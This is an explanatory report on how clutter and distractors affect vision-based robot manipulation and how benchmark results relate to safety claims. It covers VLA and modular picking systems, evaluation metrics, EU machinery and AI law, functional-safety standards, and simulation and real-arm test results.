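# Clutter and Distractor Robustness of Vision-Based Robot Manipulation as Safety Evidence

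## Distractors, clutter and the robots they affect

Vision-based manipulation robots use camera images to find, grasp, move and release objects. Warehouse operators use them to pick goods from bins, and some hospitals use them to fetch supplies. In both places the wanted item usually lies among others that the robot should leave alone, some of which look much like it or lie on top of it. Robots tend to do worse in such scenes than in tidy ones. Clutter robustness is the degree to which a robot keeps doing its job as the scene fills up, and researchers measure it in laboratories and in simulation. Buyers, auditors and regulators need related but different evidence that the robot will not hurt anyone where it will work.

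The *target* is the object that the robot is instructed to handle or follow. A *distractor* is any object in the scene that plays no part in the task, so the same packet of batteries can be a distractor for one order and the target for the next. When the task is only to empty a bin, there are no distractors, because the robot can pick any item. Tarsi, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pickalo* that methods that predict grasps directly from sensor data usually aim for any stable grasp. If a vendor measured its picking rate that way, the rate gives a buyer little evidence of how well the robot can find one named bottle.

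*Clutter* is the overall crowding of the scene, which depends on the number of objects, their spacing, similarity and overlap, and the background. *Occlusion* occurs when another object hides some or all of the target from the camera. Distractors can cause trouble by hiding the target, resembling it or getting in the arm's way. *Distracted Robot* (Rasouli, Alban and colleagues, 2025) adds a less obvious way, in which the robot's control program wrongly associates distractors with the task.

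A distractor can matter for safety even when it is irrelevant to the instruction. *SafeStage* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must move a coffee can onto a plate while a white bottle rests on the can. The instruction does not mention the bottle. If the robot moves the can straight away, the bottle falls, but a conventional test still records a success because the can reaches the plate.

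### One pick, built two ways

Engineers have two main ways to build a robot that can pick an ordered item, such as a bottle of shampoo, from a bin of mixed goods.

The classical approach to manipulation splits the job into modules that detect the object, plan a grasp and move the arm. Tarsi and colleagues built such a system for small industrial parts. A camera on the robot's wrist takes a pair of images, from which software computes a depth map, the distance to each visible point. A neural network outlines each object it detects, and another module fits a stored 3D model to each outline to estimate the object's position and orientation. The arm changes its viewpoint between picks, so a part hidden by its neighbours from one angle may be visible from another. The system acts only on estimates supported by at least two views.

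The software then chooses a grasp from a list, prepared in advance, of places where two fingers could press on the object from opposite sides. It ranks these grasps by a weighted sum of four scores, which favours a straight-down approach, little wrist rotation, a confident position estimate and objects near the top of the pile. It works down the ranking until it finds a grasp that the arm can reach without hitting anything. Obstacles include the bin, recognised objects and any region where the depth map shows something unrecognised. The arm then descends, closes its fingers, lifts the object, moves it and lets go.

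Other modular systems use different parts or a different order. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025), from Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse arm for which software proposes many suction picks, each with its own coordinates, gripper angle and choice of suction pistons. A learned model then estimates how likely each pick is to succeed. The system in *Seg2Grasp* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) outlines the objects first, then chooses a suction point, and identifies the object last. An assessor should find out at which step a system settles which object to take, because a look-alike can cause it to choose the wrong one at that step.

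A vision-language-action model, or VLA, does the same pick without such a list of steps. It is a *policy*, a learned program that turns camera images, and often a spoken or written instruction, into robot movements. VLAs differ from other policies in that developers build them on a large pretrained model. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three components that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers. A language model combines these with the instruction ("put the shampoo in the tote") and, in many systems, with the current position of the arm's joints. An action decoder turns the result into movement commands, often several at a time. The robot carries out these commands, takes a new image and repeats the process until the bottle is in the tote or time runs out.

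A vision-language-action model (VLA) does not have to label the shampoo or check a path for collisions. If a classical system asked for shampoo takes the conditioner instead, an engineer can look up the outline, the position estimate or the planned path and see which one was wrong. A VLA generally leaves no such record. An auditor must therefore rely more on tests of what the robot does, which makes the quality of those tests especially important.

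Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a closed gripper does not confirm a secure grasp. At the end of the pick, a robot of either design therefore needs further evidence, from a camera or a touch sensor, that it holds the right object.

Some robots have to follow a target without grasping it. In this task, called embodied visual tracking, the robot identifies a designated target in its own camera images and steers to keep following it. *TrackVLA* (2025) divides the skill into recognising the target and planning a route. The output is typically a series of waypoints, the next few places to drive to. *ReferTrack* (2026) describes a policy that draws numbered boxes around the pedestrians in view, picks the box that fits the instruction, and computes waypoints from that choice, using a short memory of the boxes it chose before. When the target is a person, the distractors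 are mostly other people, and *VLX-Go* (Lee, Ying and Zhao, 2026) treats following someone among them as much harder than following someone alone.

### Why an irrelevant object can change what a robot does

A bowl standing out of the arm's way can cause a failure because of how policies learn. The reason is less obvious than when a box blocks the arm.

Most VLAs learn by behaviour cloning. People steer a robot through a task many times, and training adjusts the policy to match their movements. Training minimises the average of −log π(demonstrated movement | images so far, instruction), where π is the probability that the policy gives to a movement. This loss is small when the policy gives a high probability to the movements people made, but it contains no information about why they made them.

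*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup. The person demonstrating the task attends to the cup, but the robot receives the whole image, including a bowl that stands to the left of the cup in every demonstration. If the gap is always 20 centimetres, "go to the cup" and "go to the point 20 centimetres right of the bowl" produce identical movements throughout the training data, so nothing in the data favours the correct rule. A policy that has learned the wrong one will reach for the wrong place when the bowl is moved.

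The problem is older than VLAs. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) noted that giving an imitating policy more information can make it perform worse. Each extra thing in the image may happen to predict the person's movements. More recent papers use the term shortcut learning, which *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines as a policy's use of a correlation that is easier to learn than the intended rule and that fails when conditions change.

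Researchers can test for a shortcut by breaking the correlation it relies on. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) used two sets of training recordings, each pairing one fruit (a banana or a watermelon) with one camera position and one background (with or without a yellow tablecloth). In the test, both fruits lay on the table, and the instruction named the one that the robot had never seen in that setting. A policy that follows the instruction should succeed, but one that has tied the camera view to a movement will move toward the wrong fruit.

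Crowded scenes tend to break many such correlations at once. A policy trained on demonstrations at clear tables never had to ignore a second bottle, so training never penalised it for being easy to distract. More recordings on clear tables would not fix this, because extra data helps only when it adds the missing variation. Learned modules inside a classical pipeline can have the same weakness. Tarsi and colleagues trained their object-outlining network on synthetic images in which simulated parts drop into a bin and settle, so the training data included piles and half-hidden parts.

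### Ten trials, four scores

Most published results are a single percentage, which depends on what the testers count. In a hypothetical test, a bin holds the target, a bottle of shampoo, along with conditioner of the same brand, a glass jar of bath salts, a bottle of drain cleaner and a dozen boxes and packets. A worker stands at a bench beside the bin. The robot tries ten times to put the shampoo in a tote, and someone rearranges the bin after each attempt.

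| Trial | What happens | Task completed | Completed without touching a distractor | Wrong object grasped | Could injure someone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Takes the shampoo, touches nothing else | yes | yes | no | no |
| 5 | Takes the shampoo, brushes a box | yes | no | no | no |
| 6 | Pushes a packet aside, takes the shampoo | yes | no | no | no |
| 7 | Takes the shampoo, knocks the glass jar out of the bin; it shatters by the worker | yes | no | no | yes |
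| 8 | Puts the conditioner in the tote | no | no | yes | no |
| 9 | Grasps the drain cleaner and drops it by the worker; the bottle splits | no | no | yes | yes |
| 10 | Fails to get a hold and stops | no | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | **7 of 10** | **4 of 10** | **2 of 10** | **2 of 10** |

The *success rate*, the share of trials in which the robot completed the task regardless of what else it touched, is 70%. The *collision-free success rate*, which some papers call the hard success rate, is 40%. There are two *wrong-object picks*, trials in which the robot grasped a distractor instead of the target. There are also two *dangerous failures*, which could lead to injury rather than only leave the task undone. The jar in trial 7 would count as a dangerous failure even if the worker had stepped away for a minute, because people normally stand there.

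Trial 7 is both a success and a dangerous failure, which Luo and colleagues call an unsafe success. They split the success rate into safe and unsafe parts. Here, if the only safety condition is that nobody could get hurt, the 70% success rate divides into 60% safe and 10% unsafe. They also warn against reading a violation rate on its own. An arm that stayed parked for all ten trials would have no dangerous failures, but no successes either. A trial can be both successful and unsafe partly because, as *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) observes, the usual definitions of success often set no limit on contact force or on how far the robot shifts other objects.

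The collision-free score removes trial 7, but it also removes trials 5 and 6, in which nothing bad happened. Pushing a packet aside may be just what a careful person would do. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) makes this objection to collision rates in general, because some contact is deliberate and a count of collisions leaves out their consequences. The score can still indicate that a robot tends to bump into things, but to learn whether anyone could have been hurt, an assessor has to know what the robot hit, how hard, and who was nearby.

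The same goes for wrong-object picks. In Trial 8, a customer gets the wrong bottle. If the bottles held medicines, the same movement could injure a patient.

### A warehouse arm and a hospital robot

Two deployments make the assessor's job concrete. Both are generic descriptions, though real machines come close to them.

The warehouse arm picks one named item at a time from a crowded bin and places it in a tote. Amazon says its Sparrow arm does much the same, and the totes then go to employees before packaging. Another Amazon robot, Vulcan, works from fabric storage compartments about a foot square, each of which holds up to ten items on average, according to the company. Amazon says Vulcan uses its camera to choose the item and the best spot to hold it by, then to check, while the suction cup takes hold, that it has the right item and nothing else. It also says Vulcan can hand over to a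 person when it cannot move something. The range of goods has no fixed limit. Wang and colleagues mention transparent containers, plastic bags that change shape, heavy boxes, and books and glasses that a bad pick can damage. The people nearby are employees, whom the operator can train and, where necessary, keep out of reach.

The hospital robot fetches supplies from a store room and takes them to a ward, so it has to drive as well as grasp. Its nearest real counterpart is Moxi, made by Diligent Robotics of Austin, Texas. According to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026), the company began rolling out a new version in August 2026, after five years of operation in what it says were more than 25 hospitals. Moxi delivers supplies, laboratory specimens and medications, and the company told The Robot Report that an average task takes 20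 to 26 minutes. WHYY's *‘I’m mesmerized’: Moxi the ‘cobot’ makes the rounds at Delaware hospital* reports that the robot has an arm for retrieving supplies and pressing lift buttons, and that it can sense people approaching.

This robot encounters distractors both on the shelf, as neighbouring packs, and in the corridor, as people. Many of those people are patients and visitors with no training, and some are unsteady on their feet. Picking the wrong object is also more serious here, because the wrong medicine can harm someone the robot never touches.

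### What a robustness score leaves open

Gao and colleagues define robustness as maintaining task performance under disturbance and change, and safety as keeping risk within stated limits. A laboratory clutter score measures robustness, as how often the robot completed its task in scenes the researchers set up, with their own objects and lighting and usually nobody walking past. Those scenes may be quite different from the ones in the robot's *operating conditions*, the written description of the scenes, objects, people and tasks for which someone approves it.

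Machine-safety engineers also want a different kind of evidence. They start with a *safety function*, a machine function whose failure raises the risk of injury, such as stopping when a person comes near. *Fourth Edition of EN ISO 13849-1*, a guide from the German accident insurers' association (DGUV) to the standard for safety-related controls, lists what the specification of such a function must include. A robot's success rate at picking from a crowded bin provides none of the main items, among them the event that triggers the function, the reaction that brings the machine to a safe state, and the performance level the function has to reach.

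The units differ too. A draft technical report from the International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2024), deals with the average frequency of a dangerous failure of the safety function. "Dangerous failure" is narrower there than in the ten trials, since it covers only the breakdown of the protective function itself, but an arm's failures can also be expressed as a frequency over time. An arm that makes 500 picks an hour and has one dangerous failure in 10,000 picks has one every 20 working hours, yet a benchmark of 300 trials would most likely record none.

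A robot with a poor clutter score may still be safe if it has good independent safeguards, such as a limit on the arm's force or a barcode check before an item leaves the station. These work even when the policy is wrong, so the clutter score mainly indicates how often they will have to act.

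## Deciding what the test results must prove

Before an assessor can judge a clutter test, someone has to write down which claim the test is meant to support. Three claims are common. The *task claim* is that the robot does its job, so the ordered item ends up in the right tote or on the right ward. The *handling claim* is that the robot's mistakes with objects, such as giving a patient the wrong medicine or dropping a glass jar at a worker's feet, will not injure anyone. The *protection claim* is that the vision system keeps people safe, for example by detecting a hand in the bin and stopping the arm. A vendor may make all three claims about one robot, or even about one camera.

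### What each claim needs

The ordinary scores are the right evidence for the task claim, provided the test scenes resemble the operating conditions. An average works here because the cost of failures grows roughly in proportion to their number. If an arm attempts 500 picks an hour and fails one in 20, people have to deal with 25 items an hour, and the buyer can work out whether the arm is still worth its price. The contract should set the minimum score.

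An average success rate is weak evidence for the handling claim, because it counts a wrong packet of plasters and a wrong packet of heart pills as equal failures. The assessor needs a list of the objects that the robot could pick by mistake, drop or knock over, the injury each could cause, and the error rate for those objects in realistic clutter. The assessor also needs evidence of the safeguards that keep an error from harming someone. Suppose a hospital robot fetches 100 items a day and takes the wrong one once in 200 picks. If a barcode check misses one wrong item in 1,000, a wrong item would get through about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years.

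That multiplication is valid only if the check fails independently of the policy. A barcode reader does not misidentify items because their packaging looks similar, but a second camera model trained on the same images as the policy could well do so. A barcode check also does nothing about a dropped jar, which might require a screen or a rule that glass never goes into that bin.

The claim that a vision system protects people depends on how rarely it misses a hand, because the arm can crush a hand the system overlooks, while an unnecessary stop wastes time. Clutter can cause misses when goods in the bin cover part of the hand or look like a glove. Most buyers would be pleased with a robot that picked correctly in 299 of 300 trials, but a hand detector that missed one hand in 300 would be alarming. The evidence therefore has to include detection tests with partly hidden hands, the time from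 detection to standstill, and what happens when a camera or processor breaks.

An assessor can tell a handling claim from a protection claim by using the definition of a safety function in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Under that definition, the function must serve a protective measure, one meant to eliminate or reduce a risk, and its failure must be able to increase that risk. Recognising shampoo is not a protective measure, even if mistaking drain cleaner for it could hurt someone. Regardless of how the product is marketed, the policy performs a safety function if the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on it to steer around people.

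### What EU law requires of the machine

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, requires the manufacturer to start with a risk assessment. The manufacturer determines the limits of the machine, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifies the hazards and estimates how likely and how severe an injury would be. To reduce the risk, it must first remove the hazard or minimise the risk by design, then add protective measures for the risk that remains, and only then warn users. For example, a manufacturer that could keep drain cleaner out of the shampoo bin should not rely on a warning in the manual instead.

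Several of the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements are relevant to clutter, and none of them specifies a permitted error rate. Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and no piece that the machine holds may fall or be ejected. A control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. No gripper can guarantee that it will never drop anything, but where the state of the art makes an objective unreachable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible.

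Most manufacturers can check their own machines against the requirements. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* (2023), a summary of the law, lists six categories that need an outside assessment in every case. Four are mechanical, such as lifts for servicing vehicles. The other two concern safety functions that rely on machine learning with self-evolving behaviour, either in a component sold separately or in a system built into a machine. For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system. A *notified body*, an organisation designated by a national authority, carries out the assessment.

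If a warehouse arm has a learned hand detector, the notified body examines the detector but not the policy that picks the goods. If the arm has a learned picking policy and an ordinary light curtain, neither machine-learning category applies. The handling claim can therefore go without outside assessment, even though a bad pick may injure someone.

The EU's AI Act takes a broader view of what matters for safety but leads to the same conclusion. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system can be a "safety component" because its failure would endanger people or property, even if safety is not its purpose. Their example is software that tunes a household gas appliance for efficiency, which counts if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide. By the same reasoning, a picking policy that could drop a bottle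 of acid beside a worker would also count.

However, the system is high-risk under this part of the Act only if it also belongs to a product that needs a third-party assessment. On a plain reading, an arm whose only learned part is its picking policy does not need one. Unless another law applies, such as medical device law, the only check on the handling claim is the manufacturer's own risk assessment, so the buyer's questions about it matter more.

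### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

Developers fix the parameters of most learned models before installing them in machines, so the models do not learn during use. Because the Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers and test houses disagree about whether a hand detector with fixed parameters needs assessment by a notified body.

The ordinary meaning of "self-evolving" suggests that it does not cover a machine whose model never changes. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats the phrase as a term for self-learning and worries about behaviour that a robot acquires after the initial risk assessment. Other parts of the regulation fit this reading. The risk assessment must include hazards from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and the rules on control systems forbid the machine to change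 its own settings during a learning phase if the change could be dangerous. These provisions would have little effect on a machine with a fixed model. And if all machine learning were self-evolving, the category could have referred to machine learning instead.

The main argument for including frozen models is based on the purpose of the rule. Mahler notes that a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles) gives data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity as the reasons for the stricter treatment. A frozen neural network depends on its training data just as much as one that keeps learning, and it is just as hard to inspect. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that coverage under the regulation depends on a system's capability and not on when the learning happened, though it does not identify the expert interpretations it relies on. The Danish Technological Institute's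 *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* acknowledges that no official definition exists. Its working definition covers software that generalises from data, whether the training took place before or during operation.

Both organisations sell assessments that a broad reading would make compulsory, which is a reason to discount their view but not to ignore it. The institute houses a notified body and may be the one deciding. The distinction is also less clear in practice. A vendor may collect images from its installed robots, retrain the model each month and send out the new version, so the robot's behaviour changes over its working life even though each version is frozen.

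A Commission guide to the regulation could narrow the disagreement. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, last amended on 11 November 2026, reports that the Commission had released four draft chapters, but that the drafting group had not yet fully approved the text on AI-supported safety functions. The guide will not be binding even when it is finished. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), Commission officials told the group that binding interpretation is up to the Court of Justice.

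The wording seems to support the narrow reading, though the purpose seems to support the broad one. While this remains unclear, a buyer should ask for third-party assessment of any learned safety function. An unnecessary assessment costs money, but a manufacturer that skips a mandatory one sells a machine that does not comply with the law.

### The move from the AI Act to machinery law

The AI Act lists the EU's product-safety laws in two sections of its Annex I. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply directly to products under Section A, but only a few of its provisions apply to products under Section B, where the product law itself has to impose the requirements on manufacturers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or Regulation 2026/1744, moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026.

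The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council, either of which can object. These must reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, training data, logging, human oversight, robustness, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

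The argument for the move is that one machine should not have to satisfy two overlapping laws. Before the amendment, Mahler found that both laws required records and some human oversight of the same systems. The Machinery Regulation required data on safety-related decisions to be kept for one year, while the AI Act required event logs to be kept for at least six months. EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should in principle no longer need one assessment of its AI component under the AI Act and another of the whole machine.

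This overstates the saving somewhat. As Mahler points out, the AI Act already included its requirements in the assessment under the product law, so the manufacturer faced two sets of requirements in one procedure. The move can remove duplicated paperwork and the difficulty of reconciling similar rules that are worded differently.

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argued against the amendment in Social Europe. It describes a forklift whose AI should brake for pedestrians but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. The driver stops just in time, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC argues that the amendment leaves such systems without AI-specific law until the Commission acts. Until then, manufacturers may rely on standards written for the AI Act, but a standard can only explain how to meet a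 legal duty, not create one.

The legal texts support only part of this complaint. The same Digital Omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for product-related AI from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date by which the machinery rules must apply. That postponement made workers wait an extra year, and would have done so even if machinery had stayed in Section A. The ETUC's statement that the Machinery Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations is also too strong, given the compulsory outside assessment and the requirement to record safety-related decisions. Those records would not help the forklift driver much, though, because the manufacturer has to keep them only to prove compliance if a national authority asks.

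Some weaknesses remain. If the Commission misses its deadline, the AI Act's requirements do not automatically apply to machinery again. The list of rules that the delegated act must reflect also omits employers' duty under the AI Act to tell workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

The third weakness is that the new requirements may not cover frozen models. They will apply only to high-risk systems, and a machine's AI counts as high-risk only if the machine needs third-party assessment. Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving" is disputed. If the forklift's frozen pedestrian detector is not self-evolving, the forklift may not need that assessment, and the 2028 requirements would not apply to the detector.

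### Robot standards and failures per hour

The law sets goals, and technical standards describe ways to meet them. The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 applies to the company that makes the robot, and Part 2 applies to the company that combines it with a gripper, a bin and a workplace. This division matters for clutter because an arm that is harmless on its own may become dangerous when it handles glass. The new edition includes earlier guidance on robots that share space with people and is more explicit about which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. It does not cover medical uses or service robots in places open to the public, so a hospital delivery robot may need to meet other standards, such as ISO 13482 for service robots.

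ISO 10218 relies on two other standards for grading reliability. ISO 13849-1 grades a safety function by *performance level*, from a (lowest) to e, and IEC 62061 grades it by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 3. Each grade corresponds to a range for the average frequency of dangerous failures of the safety function itself.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level (ISO 13849-1) | SIL (IEC 62061) | Average time between failures at the worst end of the range |
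|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 to 0.0001 | a | none | 10,000 hours (about 1 year of continuous running) |
| 0.000003 to 0.00001 | b | 1 | 100,000 hours (11 years) |
| 0.000001 to 0.000003 | c | 1 | 333,000 hours (38 years) |
| 0.0000001 to 0.000001 | d | 2 | 1 million hours (114 years) |
| below 0.0000001 | e | 3 | 10 million hours (over 1,000 years) |

Under ISO 13849-1, engineers choose the performance level a safety function needs by asking how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Suppose an arm could break a worker's fingers, the worker reaches into the bin many times a shift, and the arm moves slowly enough for the worker to pull away. The injury is serious, the exposure is frequent, and the harm is avoidable, so the function needs level d. If the arm moved too fast for anyone to react, the function would need level e.

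The arm in the previous section had one dangerous failure every 20 working hours, or 0.05 an hour, which is 500 times the upper limit for level a. The comparison is loose, because the bands do not apply to an arm's everyday work, but it shows how much safeguards may have to reduce the risk from a fairly capable picking robot.

A learned hand detector is a protective function, so the scale applies to it more directly. If a hand enters the arm's path four times an hour, the detector must miss fewer than one hand in four million to stay below one dangerous miss in a million hours. No laboratory clutter test includes anywhere near that many trials.

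An engineer can still calculate a respectable figure for a detector that overlooks hands. The standards' calculations cover hardware: how long parts last, whether a second channel takes over, and how reliably the system detects its own faults. For software, the standards require disciplined specification, review and testing, but they assign no failure rate to mistakes in the code. When a neural network mistakes a gloved hand for a packet, no part has failed, and the same image would produce the same error on new hardware. A vendor can therefore quote PL d for its camera and computer while the model running on them misses hands far more often than PL d allows. An assessor who sees "PL d" on a learned vision system should ask whether the figure includes recognition errors.

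### What the standards offer on machine learning

Neither ISO 13849-1 nor IEC 62061 contains a method for estimating how often a learned model will misread a scene. The software part of IEC 61508, the general standard behind IEC 62061, recommends against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. That recommendation dates from 2010 and does not cover recognizing people. ISO 10218:2025 applies the same requirements for risk assessment and safety functions to robots with learned policies as to other robots, but it contains no test of the policy itself.

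ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, groups uses of AI by how closely they bear on a safety function. In the most critical group, the AI is part of the safety function and can act on its own decision, as when a learned detector stops the arm. In another group, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. A picking policy may belong there if its mistakes in clutter trigger the protective systems more often than their designers planned. In the least critical group, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function well enough that the AI cannot affect it.

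The report also sorts AI technology into three groups by how well existing methods can deal with it. Models in the first group are simple enough for the ordinary functional-safety standards. Those in the second need additional properties and techniques before anyone can argue that they are safe enough, and the report discusses these. No adequate set of methods is known for the third. A large vision-language-action model clearly does not belong in the first group, but it is debatable which of the other two it belongs in. The most practical idea in the report is to surround the learned system with conventional, independent safeguards.

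A technical report offers information and imposes no requirements, so a vendor cannot meaningfully claim to "comply" with one. Standards with requirements may take time. In April 2025 the rapporteur for the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC told the European Commission's expert group that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He suggested that this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. The Commission had by then formally asked for standards covering AI-powered safety features.

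### A threshold for distractors

None of these laws and standards appears to set a minimum success rate in clutter, a maximum rate of wrong-object picks, or the number or similarity of distractors that a test must include. The AI Act comes closest. Its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and requires their instructions to declare the accuracy achieved, but it gives no figure for "appropriate". Compliance with ISO 10218 does not show a buyer whether the arm can distinguish similar products, such as shampoo and conditioner.

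A threshold therefore has to come from the application, and a hospital can calculate one from the harm it will accept. In the earlier example, the robot fetched 100 items a day and a barcode check missed one wrong item in 1,000. If the hospital will accept one wrong item reaching a ward in ten years, or 365,000 fetches, the robot may pick the wrong object no more than once in 365 attempts. The example robot, with one error in 200, would fail. The hospital might accept far fewer errors with dangerous medicines, and could repeat the calculation for those items alone. If staff stopped using the barcode reader because it was slow, the robot's error rate would have to be a thousand times lower to give the same protection.

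## How clutter makes grasping and placing fail

In clutter, a robot may go for the wrong object, lose sight of the right one behind others, hit something on the way, fail to grip the object, or drop it afterwards. A safeguard against one of these failures may not prevent another, so an assessor needs to know which failures a robot is prone to, and how often they happen, before choosing safeguards.

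### Two tests of learned policies

Rasouli and colleagues generated 6,000 cluttered scenes in SIMPLER, a simulator that sets a simulated arm and objects against backgrounds made from real data. The robot had six tasks: pick up a cola can, move one object next to another, stack cubes, and put a spoon, a carrot or an eggplant in its place. The researchers added between 1 and 12 distractors to each scene, drawn at random from 61 household objects, and left out any that would make the instruction ambiguous. The scenes were a good deal easier than a full bin because the researchers kept a gap between objects, so nothing lay in piles, and discarded scenes in which the robot's camera could see less than half of the target or the gripper could not grasp it.

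The clutter score for each scene builds on *feature congestion*, a measure that vision scientists developed for images. The method computes the covariance of the colours, contrasts and edge directions in each part of an image, which describes how widely they spread and how they vary together. It repeats this at several scales and combines the results into one number. Where the spread is wide, one more object hardly stands out, and the score is high. A table strewn with bright packets therefore scores higher than a plain one.

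Feature congestion is computed from a flat image, so it doesn't account for objects hidden behind others or for how much room the arm has to move. Rasouli and colleagues therefore computed it from both the robot's own camera and a camera looking straight down, and combined the two scores into a measure called dual-view feature congestion. They give no formula for the combination, so another laboratory could not reproduce the scores exactly. They grouped the scenes by score and drew equally from each group, so the average results describe an even spread of clutter levels, which few workplaces would have.

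| Policy | Success in the original scenes | Success with clutter | Success without touching a distractor | Trials with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT | 74% | 48% | 10% | 87% |
| π0 | 71% | 47% | 9% | 84% |
| SpatialVLA | 59% | 24% | 8% | 68% |
| OpenVLA | 53% | 26% | 7% | 59% |
| Octo | 17% | 12% | 1% | 87% |

All five policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Octo and OpenVLA were trained on only one of the two relevant datasets and tested only on the matching tasks, so their rows are not comparable with those of the other three. SpatialVLA lost the most, 35 percentage points.

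Success generally fell as the clutter score rose. CogACT and π0 declined at first, levelled off in the middle range and fell again in the most cluttered scenes, whereas SpatialVLA reached its lowest point about halfway. The score is thus a fair predictor of task failure but a poor predictor of danger, because it measures how busy a scene looks. A patterned tablecloth raises the score without giving the arm anything to hit, while a clear glass bottle in front of a plain wall would hardly change the score, even though the arm could hit it.

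The researchers repeated the test with a real arm in 216 scenes, which covered four skills, six numbers of distractors (from none to 16) and nine arrangements of each. They tested only π0, after fine-tuning it on 42 demonstrations per skill at tables with no distractors. Success again tended to fall as clutter rose, and the robot sometimes went for the wrong object even with only one distractor. The average success rate was 47%, the same as in simulation, but the robot collided with something in 38% of trials, compared with 84% in simulation. The real table gave the arm more space, and the real scenes generally had lower clutter scores. The simulated collision rates therefore can't be used to predict how often a robot will collide with things in another workplace.

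In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026) built denser scenes. Their benchmark has eight tasks in simulated homes, with 500 or 1,000 scenes per task. In two of the tasks, a program moves loose objects close around the target or on top of it and lets them settle before the robot must lift it. The researchers tested five policies that had not been trained on these tasks. Four were VLAs, and the fifth, DreamZero, was a "world action model", which predicts how the scene will change as well as how to move.

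No policy succeeded in more than 30% of any task's scenes. The best success rate was 18% with objects around the target and 14% with objects on top of it. No policy retrieved an object from a closed drawer. Two other tasks also add objects, but none is a distractor because the robot must pack them all into a box.

To make sure that each scene was solvable, Guru and colleagues kept only those in which a scripted planner with full knowledge of the scene could lift the target. The planner did not avoid collisions and could knock objects over, so some scenes may have no solution that leaves the neighbouring objects undisturbed. The policies could also knock objects over and still succeed, because the simulator recorded a success as soon as the robot lifted the target.

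Rasouli and colleagues found that success stopped falling after about five distractors. Guru and colleagues found that it declined almost steadily as neighbours accumulated, and with five or more it was less than half of what it had been with none. The results most likely differ because Rasouli and colleagues counted distractors anywhere on the table and kept them apart, while Guru and colleagues counted only those within a small radius of the target. A sixth object at the far end of a table changes little, but a sixth object against the target blocks another direction of approach. A test report that gives only the total number of objects in a scene therefore omits information an assessor needs about how close they are to the target.

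### Going for the wrong object

Guru and colleagues watched 611 attempts by three of their policies to pick a target from among close neighbours, and sorted them by outcome.

| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper touched no object that it could have grasped | 177 | 29% |
| Right object, but the grasp failed | 159 | 26% |
| Wrong object | 157 | 26% |
| Success | 92 | 15% |
| Right object, but a collision with a neighbour spoiled the attempt | 26 | 4% |

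In scenes with more than one object near the target, about 30% of attempts were labeled as wrong-object failures, and these failures accounted for almost all of the drop in success compared with sparser scenes. The label covers any attempt in which the gripper touched a different object, whether or not it took hold, so the share of wrong-object picks must be lower. These policies would still be far too error-prone for a hospital that can accept only one wrong pick in 365, although its store room would probably be tidier than these scenes.

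A robot can also take the wrong object when it looks little like the target. In the simulated scenes of Rasouli and colleagues, one robot took a screwdriver instead of a spoon, which has a similar shape, but another took a blue, box-shaped can of meat instead of a green, cylindrical can of lemonade. An assessor who tests only similar packages would miss errors like the second. That error may come from a shortcut of the kind described earlier, but the study did not test this.

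The policies also missed by different distances. When CogACT failed to reach the target, the gripper had usually come close. π0's misses were more scattered, some more than half a metre from the target, which suggests that it was more likely to head for something else. For a buyer, a near miss may only waste time, whereas a movement toward the wrong end of the bin may bring the arm to an object that nobody expected it to touch.

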